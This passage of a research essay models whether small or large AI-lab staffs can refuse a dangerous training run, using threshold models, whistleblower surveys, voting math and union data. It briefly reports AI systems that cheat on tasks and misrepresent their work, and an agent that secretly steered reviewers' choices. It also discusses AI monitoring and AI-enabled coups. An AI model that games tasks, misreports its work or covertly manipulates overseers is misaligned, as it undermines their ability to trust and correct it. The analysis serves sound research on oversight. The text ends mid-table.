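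Granovetter also considered a crowd of 100 drawn at random from a large population in which 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%. The chance that the crowd contains no instigator is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same formula gives 67% for a staff of 40 and practically zero for a staff of 4,000. On these assumptions, most small staffs would have nobody willing to refuse first. A small staff that did have an instigator would usually have only one, whom the leaders could dismiss, while the large staff would have about 40.

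How much those extra people protect the large staff depends on how employees set their thresholds. If they respond to the number of colleagues who have refused, the large staff is much harder to stop. With 40 people at each threshold from 0 to 99, if leaders dismiss one instigator, the other 39 are still enough to bring in everyone with a threshold of 39 or less, and then the rest.

If employees respond to the proportion of staff who have refused, one dismissal can matter in a large staff too, but only when support is barely sufficient to begin with. If instead 5% of staff will refuse first and the next group joins once 3% have refused, two people go first at the lab of 40. If the leaders dismiss one of them, the other makes up only 2.6% of the remaining staff, and the next group doesn't join. At the lab of 4,000, 200 people go first, and the leaders would have to dismiss 83 of them to get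 the same result.

A small staff's refusal is easiest to stop when few people are willing to start and everyone else waits to see what happens. It is harder to stop if people can talk first. Rioters in Granovetter's model respond only to what others have already done, but 40 employees in a meeting could agree to refuse together, so nobody would have to go first. To prevent that, the leaders would have to find the organisers before the meeting.

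Friendship could also fill a gap in the chain. Granovetter considered a person who joins a riot only when half the crowd has, and who counts each friend as two strangers. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, she would normally stay out. But if 15 of her 20 friends there are rioting, she perceives 63 rioters out of 120 people, or 52.5%, and joins. This might help a small staff whose members know each other well. Still, when his team simulated such friendships in the crowd with the missing threshold, the riot rarely grew beyond five to ten people.

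### Choosing who stays

Leaders who shrink a staff can use the cuts to remove potential dissenters without punishing anyone for a particular act.

Suppose 20% of a staff of 4,000 would refuse to work on a dangerous run, and the leaders want to keep 40 people. If they chose at random, they would keep about eight refusers. But suppose they correctly suspect 80% of the refusers, wrongly suspect 20% of everyone else, and choose only from the people they don't suspect. They would then be choosing from 160 refusers and 2,560 others, so the 40 who stay would include only two or three refusers on average. If it takes four refusers to stop a run, the chance of keeping at least four falls from about 97% to 21%.

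Leaders may select a compliant staff without intending to. A manager who keeps the colleagues he finds easiest to work with may remove most of the dissenters, and people unhappy with the lab's direction may already have left. Selection is harder when leaders badly need particular skills or when dissenters have learned to keep quiet.

Another of Granovetter's results suggests that removing a few people could greatly reduce how many others refuse. He modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number who eventually joined rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2. A wider spread produces more people willing to act early. By removing some of them, leaders could turn a refusal by almost everyone into a refusal by a handful, while a survey of average opinion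 would show little change.

Leaders of a small lab also have more control over hiring. The founder of a lab with 50 staff can interview every candidate, while the leaders of a lab of thousands have to leave most hiring to managers, who may have different views from theirs. A founder could use this control to hire obedient people, but one who cares about safety might look for staff who would object to a reckless run. Those people would still be there if the founder later changed course or a new leader took over.

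### What surveys of whistleblowers show

There is little evidence on whether small employers retaliate more often. Research on whistleblowers describes the forms retaliation takes better than it measures how retaliation rates vary with staff size.

*Understanding and responding to victimisation of whistleblowers*, by Dussuyer and Smith for the Australian Institute of Criminology, draws on interviews with 36 whistleblowers and 21 people who handled whistleblowers' reports. None of the 36 still worked for the organisation they had reported. Bullying, harassment and exclusion were the most common forms of retaliation. One person who handled reports described a hospital employee who had reported accounting malpractice. Managers asked the employee to repeat the allegations to the accused. The employee refused, and managers had them filling rabbit holes in a park the next day.

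The researchers found their whistleblowers through a reporting hotline and a support association, and few of those contacted agreed to take part. They warn that people with severe experiences may be overrepresented, and they did not try to measure how common retaliation is. Their interviews do support the idea that people worry about exposure, since about 60% of the whistleblowers wanted to remain anonymous to their employers. The study also cites a survey in which Victoria's anti-corruption commission questioned 1,480 suppliers to public bodies. Of the 276 who said they were unlikely to report corruption in procurement, 36% said one reason was that they did not believe their details would remain anonymous.

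Roberts and colleagues drew on a larger project that covered more than 300 Australian public agencies and over 10,000 individual survey responses. They report that most organisations still struggled to support and protect people who came forward. A large employer with a formal policy may therefore also protect dissenters badly.

Small employers are less likely to have a formal policy. Khoshabi cites a study in which 35.6% of small organisations had no system for handling concerns or only an improvised one. She adds that the responsibility often falls heavily on one person, particularly a manager. At a lab of 40, that manager might well be one of the people who approved the run.

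The most direct comparison by size comes from Safecall, a company that sells reporting hotlines, so it deserves some caution. Safecall's *Benchmark results by company size* sorts the reports the company receives into named, anonymous and what it calls semi-anonymous.

| Employees | Anonymous reports | Named reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0–249 | 67% | 12% |
| 250–499 | 40% | 44% |
| 500–1,499 | 66% | 17% |
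| 50,000 or more | 52% | 32% |

People who make reports at the smallest companies give their names much less often than those at the largest, as one would expect if they felt more exposed. The reporting method doesn't seem to explain the difference. Online reports are more often anonymous than phone calls, and small companies get more of their reports online, but even among online reports, 70% are anonymous at the smallest companies and 54% at the largest.

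Companies with 250 to 499 employees don't fit the pattern, and Safecall publishes percentages without the number of reports behind them, so some of the variation may be chance. Its smallest category also includes companies with several times the staff of a 40-person lab. More importantly, the figures cover only the choices of people who reported, not those who stayed silent. Safecall also records complaints of victimisation, which usually means punishing someone for having complained. These make up no more than 2% of personnel reports at companies of any size, which gives no sign that small employers retaliate more. But people who have suffered retaliation may not use the same hotline again.

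### Whether a small lab can afford to punish

One reply is that losing anyone does more harm to a small lab. Dismissing three people would remove 7.5% of the staff at a lab of 40, but less than 0.1% at a lab of 4,000. If the three are the only people who understand part of the system, dismissing them could delay the run longer than their refusal would have. An engineer who knows this may reasonably doubt that her leaders will carry out a threat to dismiss her.

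The reply that leaders need an engineer's work is strongest when the punishment is dismissal during a dispute. Leaders could instead withhold her next share award, and they would keep her work unless she left over it. They could also wait to dismiss her until the training run has finished and they need her less. And if the threat of dismissal frightens enough people into complying, leaders don't have to carry it out and lose anyone's work.

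A joint refusal makes dismissal harder. If 15 of 40 people refuse, the lab may be unable to operate without them, even though it could manage without any one of them. The leaders might then dismiss two organisers and offer to forgive the other 13, each of whom would again have to decide individually whether to keep refusing. But even the threat of losing all 15 would deter the leaders much less if AI systems could do their work.

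## The case that replaceability matters more than headcount

A refusal puts pressure on leaders only if stopping the work would hurt them, and headcount is a poor guide to how much. Some writers on AI therefore expect employees' power to depend mainly on how badly the company needs them, and to fall as AI systems learn to do their jobs.

In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026), Lovely calls researchers at the leading labs an irreplaceable part of training new models and takes their enormous pay as a sign of their bargaining power. But these researchers are also trying to build systems that can do AI research without them. If they succeed, he tells them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours", because companies could substitute computer chips for their most expensive workers.

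Lovely believes irreplaceable staff have a lot of influence over whether a lab signs a military contract, but doubts they could turn it away from automating research, which is what its leaders want most. He also describes a letter from more than 600 Google employees that failed to stop the company's latest military deal. Being hard to replace may give staff little power unless leaders believe the staff will stop working.

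Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, makes a similar argument about whole societies. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, and this need spreads power. AI systems loyal to one person could remove that need. After a coup, citizens' strikes might achieve nothing because AI workers could replace the strikers. The same reasoning applies to a lab's staff, and may apply there sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues think, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that AI may well take over AI research before most other work, because the research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

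Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power, including those within companies, work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They do not discuss staff refusals, but their argument gives a different reason to expect employees to lose power. Leaders with private access to a far more capable system might use it to anticipate a refusal or to persuade key people not to join. Staff could then lose a dispute even while the company still needed them.

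### Two labs of forty people

Suppose two labs each employ 40 people. At the specialist lab, each person has knowledge of the training system that no colleague or AI model has, and losing any five people would halt the work for 90 days. At the automated lab, AI systems do the work and the 40 people approve it. If all 40 left, the leaders would need two days to reassign the approvals.

If each day of delay costs the leaders $2 million, five people at the specialist lab can cost them $180 million, while the whole staff of the automated lab can cost them only $4 million. If the staff wanted to cancel a training run, and canceling it would cost the leaders $100 million, the specialist lab's leaders would lose less by canceling, while the automated lab's leaders would lose less by letting everyone go. The automated lab's staff might still win an extra one-day safety test, since agreeing to it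 would cost less than replacing them.

Headcount doesn't change this. An automated lab with 4,000 approvers could also carry on two days after they left, and a specialist lab that hired 3,960 salespeople would still depend on the same few experts.

The advantages Olson saw in a small group matter little at the automated lab. Even if all 40 employees refuse, they cannot stop the run, so no single employee's refusal can decide whether it continues.

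Replaceable staff are also easier to dismiss. In the earlier example of a leak, the leaders of a 40-person lab narrowed the search to five suspects. At the specialist lab, dismissing all five would halt the work, so the leaders would have to find the right one or let the matter drop. The automated lab's leaders could dismiss all five that afternoon. They would also have no reason to spend $100 million persuading 20 people not to join a refusal that could cost them only $4 million.

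An employee can disclose a dangerous plan even if the company doesn't need her work, so the approvers could still disclose one if they knew about it, but they might not. Forethought warns that once AI systems can develop AI, only senior leaders may still have access to the most capable models. An approver who sees only a summary of each experiment has little to disclose.

### How much the work still depends on people

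Evidence from 2026 suggests that the large labs still resemble the specialist lab in important ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people there set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's AI agents can do substantial pieces of research, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

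An assessment of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, supports this. METR examined the company between August and October using internal data and staff interviews. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Most of that came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published assessment leaves out most of the decisive evidence, so outsiders cannot check it fully.

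Choosing what to study also still seems hard for AI. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested how well automated systems could reconstruct the ideas behind human research. They scored 0.49 on empirical analysis, 0.32 on new methods and 0.18 on benchmarks and evaluation. More detailed directions consistently improved the results, which suggests that human guidance supplied something the systems lacked. However, a system that fails to reproduce a researcher's idea may still have produced a different good one.

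None of this shows that a lab needs any particular person. When an agent gets stuck, perhaps any competent researcher could fix the problem. An employee has more leverage when they know undocumented things about the company's systems, but AI seems to be eroding that advantage. OpenAI reports that researchers are posting fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours because few people came. Colleagues say the agents are very good at troubleshooting internal infrastructure.

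The volume of work that agents do is a less useful guide. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in August, and Pistillo and colleagues put the figure at 5.7 for November. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the August figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Heavy use of agents might even give staff more leverage. If the agents need a particular researcher's direction, each day she refused to work in November would also stop 5.7 days of agent work. If they can carry on without her, her refusal would stop almost no work.

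OpenAI also published figures showing what happened when it had to restrict work on one model. On 7 August it tightened security around Astra, its most capable model at the time. In the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the lost computing power, so the total barely changed. A staff refusal limited to one model might likewise slow only that model and not the company's research as a whole. Leaders could find it easy to concede, because their chips would stay busy. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI's researchers were willing to move to other projects. A staff that refused those projects too would do the company far more harm.

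### Whether the last people to stay are the hardest to replace

The main objection to the pessimistic view is that companies automate the easiest jobs first. The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a research intern for most tasks, and that internships there are likely to be scarce. If labs continue to replace junior staff first, the 40 people left should be those whose work AI does worst.

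Each of them could then have more power than each of the original 4,000 had. Suppose the work that still needs people is spread evenly among them, and everything else waits for it. Five people would do 0.125% of that work in a staff of 4,000 and 12.5% in a staff of 40. OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

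That waiting gives leaders a strong reason to remove the people. Without it, the same sessions would finish in a fifth of the time. Staff power might rise as the headcount falls, then collapse when AI learns the last few tasks. This would fit Lovely's claim that staff power is near its peak. He expected full automation of AI research to come after the end of 2026. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could, with less human input, set its own research questions, which is much of what the remaining people do now.

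The last tasks that require people might also need very few of them. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), which describes an automated research system, found that full automation lowered quality where the work required expert judgment, and that human help was most valuable at a few decision points. One mode of the system concentrates human help on six of them. A large lab runs many projects at once, but if each needs advice at only six points, a few willing experts might keep the most important ones going while their colleagues refuse.

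An employee whom AI cannot replace may still be replaceable by another person. A lab that has shrunk from 4,000 employees to 40 could try to rehire from among 3,960 former employees, many of whom will know its systems well, while a lab that had always employed 40 would have no such pool. The former employees' knowledge would go out of date, perhaps quickly, but in the first months after the cuts it could weaken the remaining staff's power to refuse.

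### Approvals, credentials and legal responsibility

Employees might be indispensable for reasons unrelated to skill. Company rules could require their approval before a training run, they might hold the credentials needed to start it, or the law might make a named person responsible for it. An AI system could do all the research and still be unable to proceed without them.

The number of people who must refuse in order to block a run depends on the approval rule. If a run needs approval from any two of 40 people, 39 must refuse. If it needs a majority, or 21 people, 20 refusers are enough, and if everyone must approve, any one person can block it. Under the two-person rule, a lab with 4,000 approvers would need 3,999 refusers. A small staff can therefore block a run more easily, but the rule can matter much more than the headcount.

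Pistillo and colleagues found that people still control the most consequential decisions at the labs, such as whether to deploy a model. But they are mostly senior: chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policies, and members of safety and security committees. Many are the leaders whom the rest of the staff would be refusing, so requiring human approval can protect a chief executive's power without giving any to the engineers below her.

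Ordinary staff review only a little of what the AI systems do. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. A handful of employees could do that, and leaders could probably replace them within days. Reviewers may also come to approve whatever the AI recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Reviewers who approve everything could still refuse, but they may not notice when they have reason to.

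Leaders can usually change a company rule, reassign a credential or appoint someone else to take legal responsibility, so an approval right gives staff lasting power only if leaders cannot remove it during a dispute. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development even after full automation becomes possible, and that employees keep their influence after AI could replace them. Someone would have to set up those arrangements deliberately, and staff are in the best position to demand them while the company still needs their work.

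### Whether the replacements would obey

The argument from replaceability also assumes that AI systems would do what the staff refused to do. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Leaders cannot rely on such systems completely, but that doesn't help staff who want a particular run stopped. The AI would have to refuse the run for reasons similar to theirs.

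Forethought wants companies to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security controls. It expects some pressure for such limits, but it also describes a scenario in which engineers ask for stronger ethical constraints on the AI that will replace them, and managers refuse because the constraints would reduce productivity. The resulting system obeys any legal order, which might well include an order to carry out a reckless training run.

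## Coordination and exposure in one calculation

An employee's choice is more likely to determine whether a refusal succeeds when the staff is small, but she is also more likely to be dismissed if she joins it. The simple model below weighs these two effects. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates.

Suppose a training run will stop if a majority of the staff refuse to work on it. Everyone decides at the same time, and an engineer believes that each of her colleagues has an independent 50% chance of refusing. Stopping the run is worth v = $1 million to her, and dismissal would cost her L = $2 million. The leaders will dismiss r of those who refuse, chosen at random, whether or not the run stops.

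If m people take part, her risk of dismissal is r/m. She has reason to join when

v × (her chance of being pivotal) > L × r/m.

Since her colleagues join half the time, m is about half of the headcount, n.

### A fixed number of dismissals

If the leaders dismiss three participants, the engineer in a lab of 41 does not join. Her chance of being pivotal is again about 12.5%, so joining is worth about $125,000 to her. But about 21 people would take part, which gives her a one in seven chance of dismissal and an expected loss of about $286,000.

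In a lab of 4,001, her chance of being pivotal is 1.26%, so joining is worth about $12,600. About 2,001 people would take part, which lowers her expected loss to about $3,000, so she joins. With a staff about a hundred times larger, she is a tenth as likely to be pivotal but a hundredth as likely to lose her job.

Somewhere between these two sizes, the benefit and the loss are equal. Her chance of being pivotal is close to √(2/(πn)), and with m = n/2 her risk of dismissal is 2r/n. She is indifferent when

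v√(2/(πn)) = 2rL/n.

Multiplying both sides by n/v gives √(2n/π) = 2rL/v, and squaring gives

n = 2πr²(L/v)².

With three dismissals, she joins a refusal only if the lab has more than about 226 staff. With one dismissal, the threshold is about 25, so she joins even in the lab of 41.

The result is very sensitive to the sums at stake, because the formula squares their ratio. If dismissal would cost her $9 million in share awards and stopping the run is still worth $1 million to her, the crossover with three dismissals rises to about 4,580, and she stays out even in the lab of 4,001. If stopping the run is worth $10 million to her instead, the crossover falls to about 46. Two engineers at the same lab could reach opposite conclusions only because one joined early and holds more stock.

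### Dismissals that grow with the staff

Now suppose the leaders dismiss 1% of the participants instead of a fixed number. The engineer's expected loss is 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, at any headcount. (In the lab of 41, 1% of the participants is a fifth of a person, which amounts to one dismissal in every five such disputes.)

| | 41 staff | 4,001 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of joining | $125,000 | $12,600 |
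| Expected loss if leaders dismiss three people | $286,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected loss if leaders dismiss 1% of participants | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The outcome is reversed. The engineer joins in the small lab and stays out in the large one, and the decision switches at about 1,590 staff.

Whether a small staff has more power to refuse depends on how quickly dismissals increase with headcount. The benefit of joining a refusal is inversely proportional to the square root of headcount, so it is a tenth as large when the staff is a hundred times larger. If leaders who would dismiss three people in the small lab would dismiss 30 in the large one, the expected loss is also a tenth as large, and headcount makes no difference. With fewer than 30 dismissals in the large lab, the large staff is in the better position to refuse, and with more than 30, the small staff is.

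Leaders who punished the same share of participants in both labs would have to dismiss 286 people in the large one, which seems unlikely given the lawsuits and publicity that would follow. Dismissing fewer than 30 is easier to imagine, so on these assumptions the large staff probably has the advantage. But the square-root rule depends on the engineer's colleagues deciding independently, and on her knowing that each is 50% likely to join.

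### When support is above or below half

In *Union Success in Representation Elections* (1999), the economist Henry Farber used the same kind of model to calculate how often a union in the United States wins a majority if each voter independently supports it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 60%, the union wins 93% of the time with 51 voters but only about 75% with 11. (Farber prints 74%, but his formula gives 75%.) If it is 40%, the union wins 7% of the time with 51 voters and 25% with 11.

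As in the earlier table of willing employees, a small staff is more likely than a large one to reach the required share when expected support is below it, and less likely when expected support is above it. If each employee has a 40% chance of joining a refusal, a staff of 41 will reach a majority about 10% of the time, while a staff of 4,001 practically never will. This effect is separate from the engineer's incentives because it takes each employee's willingness as given.

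A large staff's advantage is smaller when the level of support is uncertain. Farber found that a model fit union win rates much better when support could vary between workplaces, and his estimates imply a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around an average of 60%. Support would be below half in about a fifth of such workplaces, so a very large staff would reach a majority about 79% of the time, compared with nearly always if support were exactly 60% everywhere. A staff of 41 would do so about 75% of the time, which reduces the large staff's advantage from about ten percentage points to about four.

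### When colleagues change their minds together

Uncertainty about support also changes the engineer's calculation. Suppose she thinks that the typical colleague is 50% likely to join, but that the true figure could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower. Her chance of being pivotal falls to about 7% in the lab of 41 and 0.08% in the lab of 4,001. Joining is then worth about $70,000 to her in the small lab and $800 in the large one. If leaders dismiss three people, her expected loss is about four times the value of joining in each lab, so she joins neither refusal. She would join in either lab if stopping the run were worth at least about $4 million to her, so headcount hardly affects her decision.

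In a large staff, individual quirks mostly cancel out, so her main uncertainty is about the mood of the staff as a whole. Doubling the headcount doubles the number of possible results within the range she thinks likely, so each result is half as likely. Her chance of being pivotal therefore nearly halves, and so does her risk of dismissal.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested which pattern fits real elections. If voters behaved like independent coin flips, the percentage margin would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In American presidential, congressional and state elections and in European national elections, margins shrank only slightly as electorates grew. They concluded that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters raised to the power 0.9.

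They attribute this to swings in opinion that move many voters at once. In a simulation, they removed the national swings from presidential results and reassigned congressional districts to states at random, which also removed regional swings. The square-root rule then fitted almost perfectly. An alarming test result or a reassuring speech by the chief executive could likewise sway many of a lab's staff at once. These electorates were far larger than any lab's staff, so the exact exponent may not carry over. But colleagues who talk every day seem unlikely to form opinions more independently than voters who have never met.

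If the exponent of 0.9 held for a lab, an engineer on a staff a hundred times larger would be about 63 times less likely to be pivotal. The large staff would keep its advantage only if it had fewer than five dismissals, compared with three at the small lab, whereas the coin-flip model allowed up to 30. This condition is much harder to meet, because a large lab could easily dismiss five people over a refusal.

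Her chance of being pivotal has a lower limit. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord. If the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak and the result is not a foregone conclusion, a voter's chance of being decisive cannot be much lower than 1 in N, where N is the number of voters.

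A large staff may also lie between the two patterns, depending on how people influence one another. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016) studied electorates divided into groups in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote*. Members of the same group share an unknown leaning, and the leanings of different groups are independent. If the groups stay small as the electorate grows, the square-root rule still holds, but the chance of being decisive is lower than with independent voters, and half as high with groups of ten. If the number of groups stays fixed and the groups grow, the chance is inversely proportional to the number of voters.

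In the lab of 4,001, an engineer would be pivotal about 0.63% of the time if the staff formed independent teams of ten, and about 0.06% of the time if they formed three equal divisions. Joining would be worth about $6,300 to her in the first case and $560 in the second. If there were three dismissals and her expected loss were $3,000, she would join only in the first case. A large lab is therefore more able to refuse when opinion forms separately in many teams than when it forms in a few big blocs, at least if nobody has organised the staff.

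### Deciding together

Now suppose the engineer and two friends in the lab of 41 agree to make the same choice. Their choice decides the outcome if 18, 19 or 20 of the other 38 employees join, which happens about 37% of the time. Joining is then worth about $373,000 to each of them, compared with an expected loss of about $273,000 if leaders dismiss three people, so all three join. If only two people coordinated, joining would be worth slightly less than the expected loss.

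If k friends decide together, the crossover falls by a factor of about k², provided the group is small compared with the staff. For three friends, it falls from 226 staff to about 25.

In the lab of 4,001, the same three friends would also triple their chance of being pivotal, but they had reason to join there anyway. And a bloc needs fewer members to have the same effect on a small staff. Le Breton and his co-authors show that a bloc keeps roughly the same chance of being decisive if its size grows with the square root of the electorate. Five friends would decide the outcome about 60% of the time in the lab of 41, while it would take a bloc of about 50 to do so in the lab of 4,001.

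Such a pact is weak because each friend would be better off breaking it. Once the other two have committed, the third friend's participation changes the outcome only about 12% of the time, so she would rather stay out unless she cares about keeping her word or what the others will think of her.

A pact by a bare majority doesn't have this problem. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed groups that obtain a good only if enough members each make a fixed contribution. They found an equilibrium in which exactly the number needed contribute, and nobody gains by changing her decision alone. If 21 named employees in the lab of 41 agree to refuse, each is certain to be pivotal, so joining is worth the full $1 million to her, much more than the expected loss of $286,000.

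Joining the pact can be worthwhile even if the engineer has some doubt about the others. If she thinks each of the other 20 is 95% likely to keep the agreement, there is a 36% chance that all of them do. Joining is then worth about $358,000, still a little more than her expected loss of about $300,000.

A list of exactly 2,001 names in the large lab would almost certainly fall short if 5% of people dropped out, so the organisers could recruit about 2,106. Each person would then have about a 4% chance of being pivotal. That chance is worth $40,000, which easily justifies a $3,000 risk. So the incentives work in the large lab too, and may be stronger. The difficulty is finding 2,106 people that reliable before the leaders find out about the list.

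These pacts also show the limits of assuming that every colleague has a 50% chance of joining. If everyone made the engineer's original calculation, nobody in the lab of 41 would join, while everyone in the lab of 4,001 would. In the larger lab, nobody would then be pivotal, and each person would have a reason to drop out. The basic model describes one person's choice given her beliefs about the others and does not predict how many people will refuse.

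### Milder retaliation and higher thresholds

Leaders might retaliate only if the refusal fails, for example because a successful group could insist on an amnesty. The refusal fails about half the time, so the expected loss from three dismissals roughly halves, and the crossover falls by three quarters to about 57 staff. In the lab of 41, joining is worth $125,000 to the engineer and her expected loss is about $143,000, so she still stays out, but only narrowly.

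A higher participation threshold has a much larger effect. Suppose 60% of the staff must refuse, and each colleague is still 50% likely to join. In the lab of 41, the engineer is pivotal if exactly 24 colleagues join, which has about a 5.7% chance of happening. In the lab of 4,001, 2,400 colleagues would have to join, which is practically impossible if they decide independently. If leaders dismiss three people, she now joins neither refusal. If they dismiss only 1% of participants, she joins only in the small lab, where joining is worth $57,000 and the expected loss is $20,000.

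This result depends on the gap between the support she expects and the support the refusal needs. If each colleague is 60% likely to join and 60% must join, the large staff regains its advantage, and the crossover with three dismissals falls to about 151. More participants share the risk, while the chance of an exact tie at the threshold hardly changes. A high threshold therefore harms a large staff mainly when people doubt they can reach it.

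If the leaders cannot run the lab after losing even one person, r is effectively zero. The engineer in the lab of 41 then has reason to join, because joining might stop the run and carries no risk. If the leaders threaten three dismissals, she should still join as long as she thinks the chance that they will carry them out is less than about 44%.

The crossover formula applies only where a majority of the staff can stop the work, so it does not apply to an automated lab whose AI systems could finish the run without them.

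### Joining one at a time

In the basic model, everyone decides at once, as they might if a letter were published with all its signatures. Employees may instead join publicly one after another while leaders watch.

*On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) models a protest that people join in turn while a government decides when to crack down. The government can punish a limited number of randomly chosen protesters, and in the basic version it can do so only once. Each protester's risk falls as the protest grows. Once the protest reaches a size the researchers call the dissuasion threshold, people no longer fear punishment enough to stay away.

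The government has a reason to wait, because once it has acted it can no longer deter anyone. But it will act if the protest is about to pass the dissuasion threshold, the size above which the threat of a crackdown no longer deters people. If a protest becomes worth joining only above that size, nobody joins, because potential protesters expect a crackdown before it gets that big.

In the two labs, this could reverse the advantage of a large staff. Suppose that joining a refusal that already has majority support is worth $100,000 to an employee, perhaps because she would be ashamed to be left out. If leaders can dismiss three people, her expected loss falls below $100,000 once more than 60 people have joined. In the lab of 4,001, a refusal needs 2,001 people before it is worth joining, far more than 60, so nobody starts. In the lab of 41, it needs only 21, and a refusal remains possible in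 the model.

Jehiel and Leduc's earlier paper, *On the Power of Reaction Time in Deterring Collective Actions* (2025), models a punisher that can act several times, each time against one person. If the punisher can react quickly and a protest needs many participants, it can deter everyone even if it can punish very few people. When people act simultaneously, however, the number it can punish matters a great deal.

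A large staff therefore benefits from shared risk mainly if its members can commit before the leaders respond. If they have to sign a public list one by one, the first few signers face the leaders almost alone, however many colleagues might have followed. A small staff needs fewer people to reach a majority, and its members can more easily agree in private beforehand.

In the 2026 model, secrecy can also work against leaders. If potential protesters cannot see how many others have joined, the government may delay a crackdown to avoid revealing the protest's size, and the protest may grow too large to deter. This is more likely at a large lab, since employees in a lab of 41 would probably know the count. Leaders who know that few people have joined could prevent this growth by publishing the number.

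## Evidence from union elections and naval mutinies

Models like these depend on guesses about how many people leaders would punish and how willing colleagues are to join. Union elections in the United States and mutinies in the Royal Navy provide some real data, because in both, groups of very different sizes defied people who could punish them.

### Why unions win more often in small units

American workers can petition for a union election once at least 30% of the group the union would represent support one. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, then holds a secret ballot, and the union wins if it gets more than half the votes. Farber compared union win rates in elections from 1952 to 1998 by the number of votes cast.

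| Votes cast | 1952 | 1978 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 78% | 59% | 62% |
| 10–19 | 74% | 50% | 57% |
| 20–49 | 72% | 47% | 52% |
| 50–99 | 71% | 42% | 48% |
| 100 or more | 69% | 31% | 37% |

Unions did better in the smallest units than in the largest in each of those years. The gap grew from 9 percentage points in 1952 to 28 in 1978 and 1979. Most of these groups were about as big as a small lab. The average election from 1995 to 1998 had 56 voters, so the table mainly compares tens of people with a few hundred.

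Olson would have expected small groups to do better, but Farber attributes their advantage largely to how unions choose which workplaces to organize and to the arithmetic of majority votes.

A union pays for a campaign whether it wins or loses. If it wins, it gains members but must also pay to represent them. In Farber's model, it should call an election when its chance of winning exceeds the cost of the campaign divided by the net value of a win. Suppose a campaign costs $2,000 per worker in a unit of 10 but $1,000 per worker in a unit of 400, because the same organisers can reach more people. If the net value of a win is $4,000 per worker in either unit, the union needs a 50% chance of winning in the small unit and a 25% chance in the large one. It will then lose a larger share of its elections in large units, even if workers there are no harder to organise.

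Unions' win rate in elections is a poor measure of their strength because unions choose which elections to call. Between 1980 and 1983, as politics and the law became less favorable to unions, the number of elections fell from 7,496 to 3,478, yet unions kept winning about 48% of them. They had apparently stopped calling many elections that they would have lost. Similarly, a lab's staff could win most of their demands and still have little power if they made only the demands they expected to win.

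The gap widened because a majority vote decides each election. When average support is close to half, a small drop in support changes the result in many large units but in fewer small ones, as in the earlier binomial calculation. In 1998, unions received an average of 48% of the votes in the largest units and won 37% of those elections. In the smallest units, they averaged 63% of the votes and won 62% of the elections.

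Farber fitted a model in which union support fell equally in units of every size, by about 13 percentage points between 1952 and 1982. Its predictions track the actual win rates closely (a correlation of 0.98), although a formal test rejects it as a complete description of the data. He therefore did not need to assume that large employers had become better at fighting unions. But he doesn't rule that out, because unions might respond to tougher employers by calling fewer elections, which would leave the win rate much the same.

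The model also does not explain why support is about 15 points lower in the largest units than in the smallest. The unions' choice of targets could be the reason, but so could stronger ties among ten colleagues than among several hundred. Farber's data cannot distinguish between these explanations and so support Olson only weakly.

Voting in a secret ballot is also much easier than refusing an order. It takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to leave it to others, and the employer normally cannot tell who voted for the union. Secrecy can fail in a very small unit, because if all five members vote for the union, the employer knows how each of them voted. The riskier work comes earlier, when somebody has to ask colleagues for their support. Campaigns that collapse at that stage never reach an election, so they do not appear in Farber's figures.

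### How often employers face charges of retaliation

Even if employers can't see the votes, they can often find out who is campaigning. Workers who believe that an employer has illegally threatened, disciplined or fired union supporters can file an unfair labour practice charge with the board. *The prevalence of unfair labor practice (ULP) charges in union elections* gives the share of completed elections in which the employer faced at least one charge. The chart comes from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stronger protection for unions. The last column below is an added illustration that divides the institute's rate by an assumed typical number of workers per unit for each row.

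| Workers in unit | Elections with a charge | Assumed typical size | Elections with a charge per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 30.2% | 6 | 5.0 |
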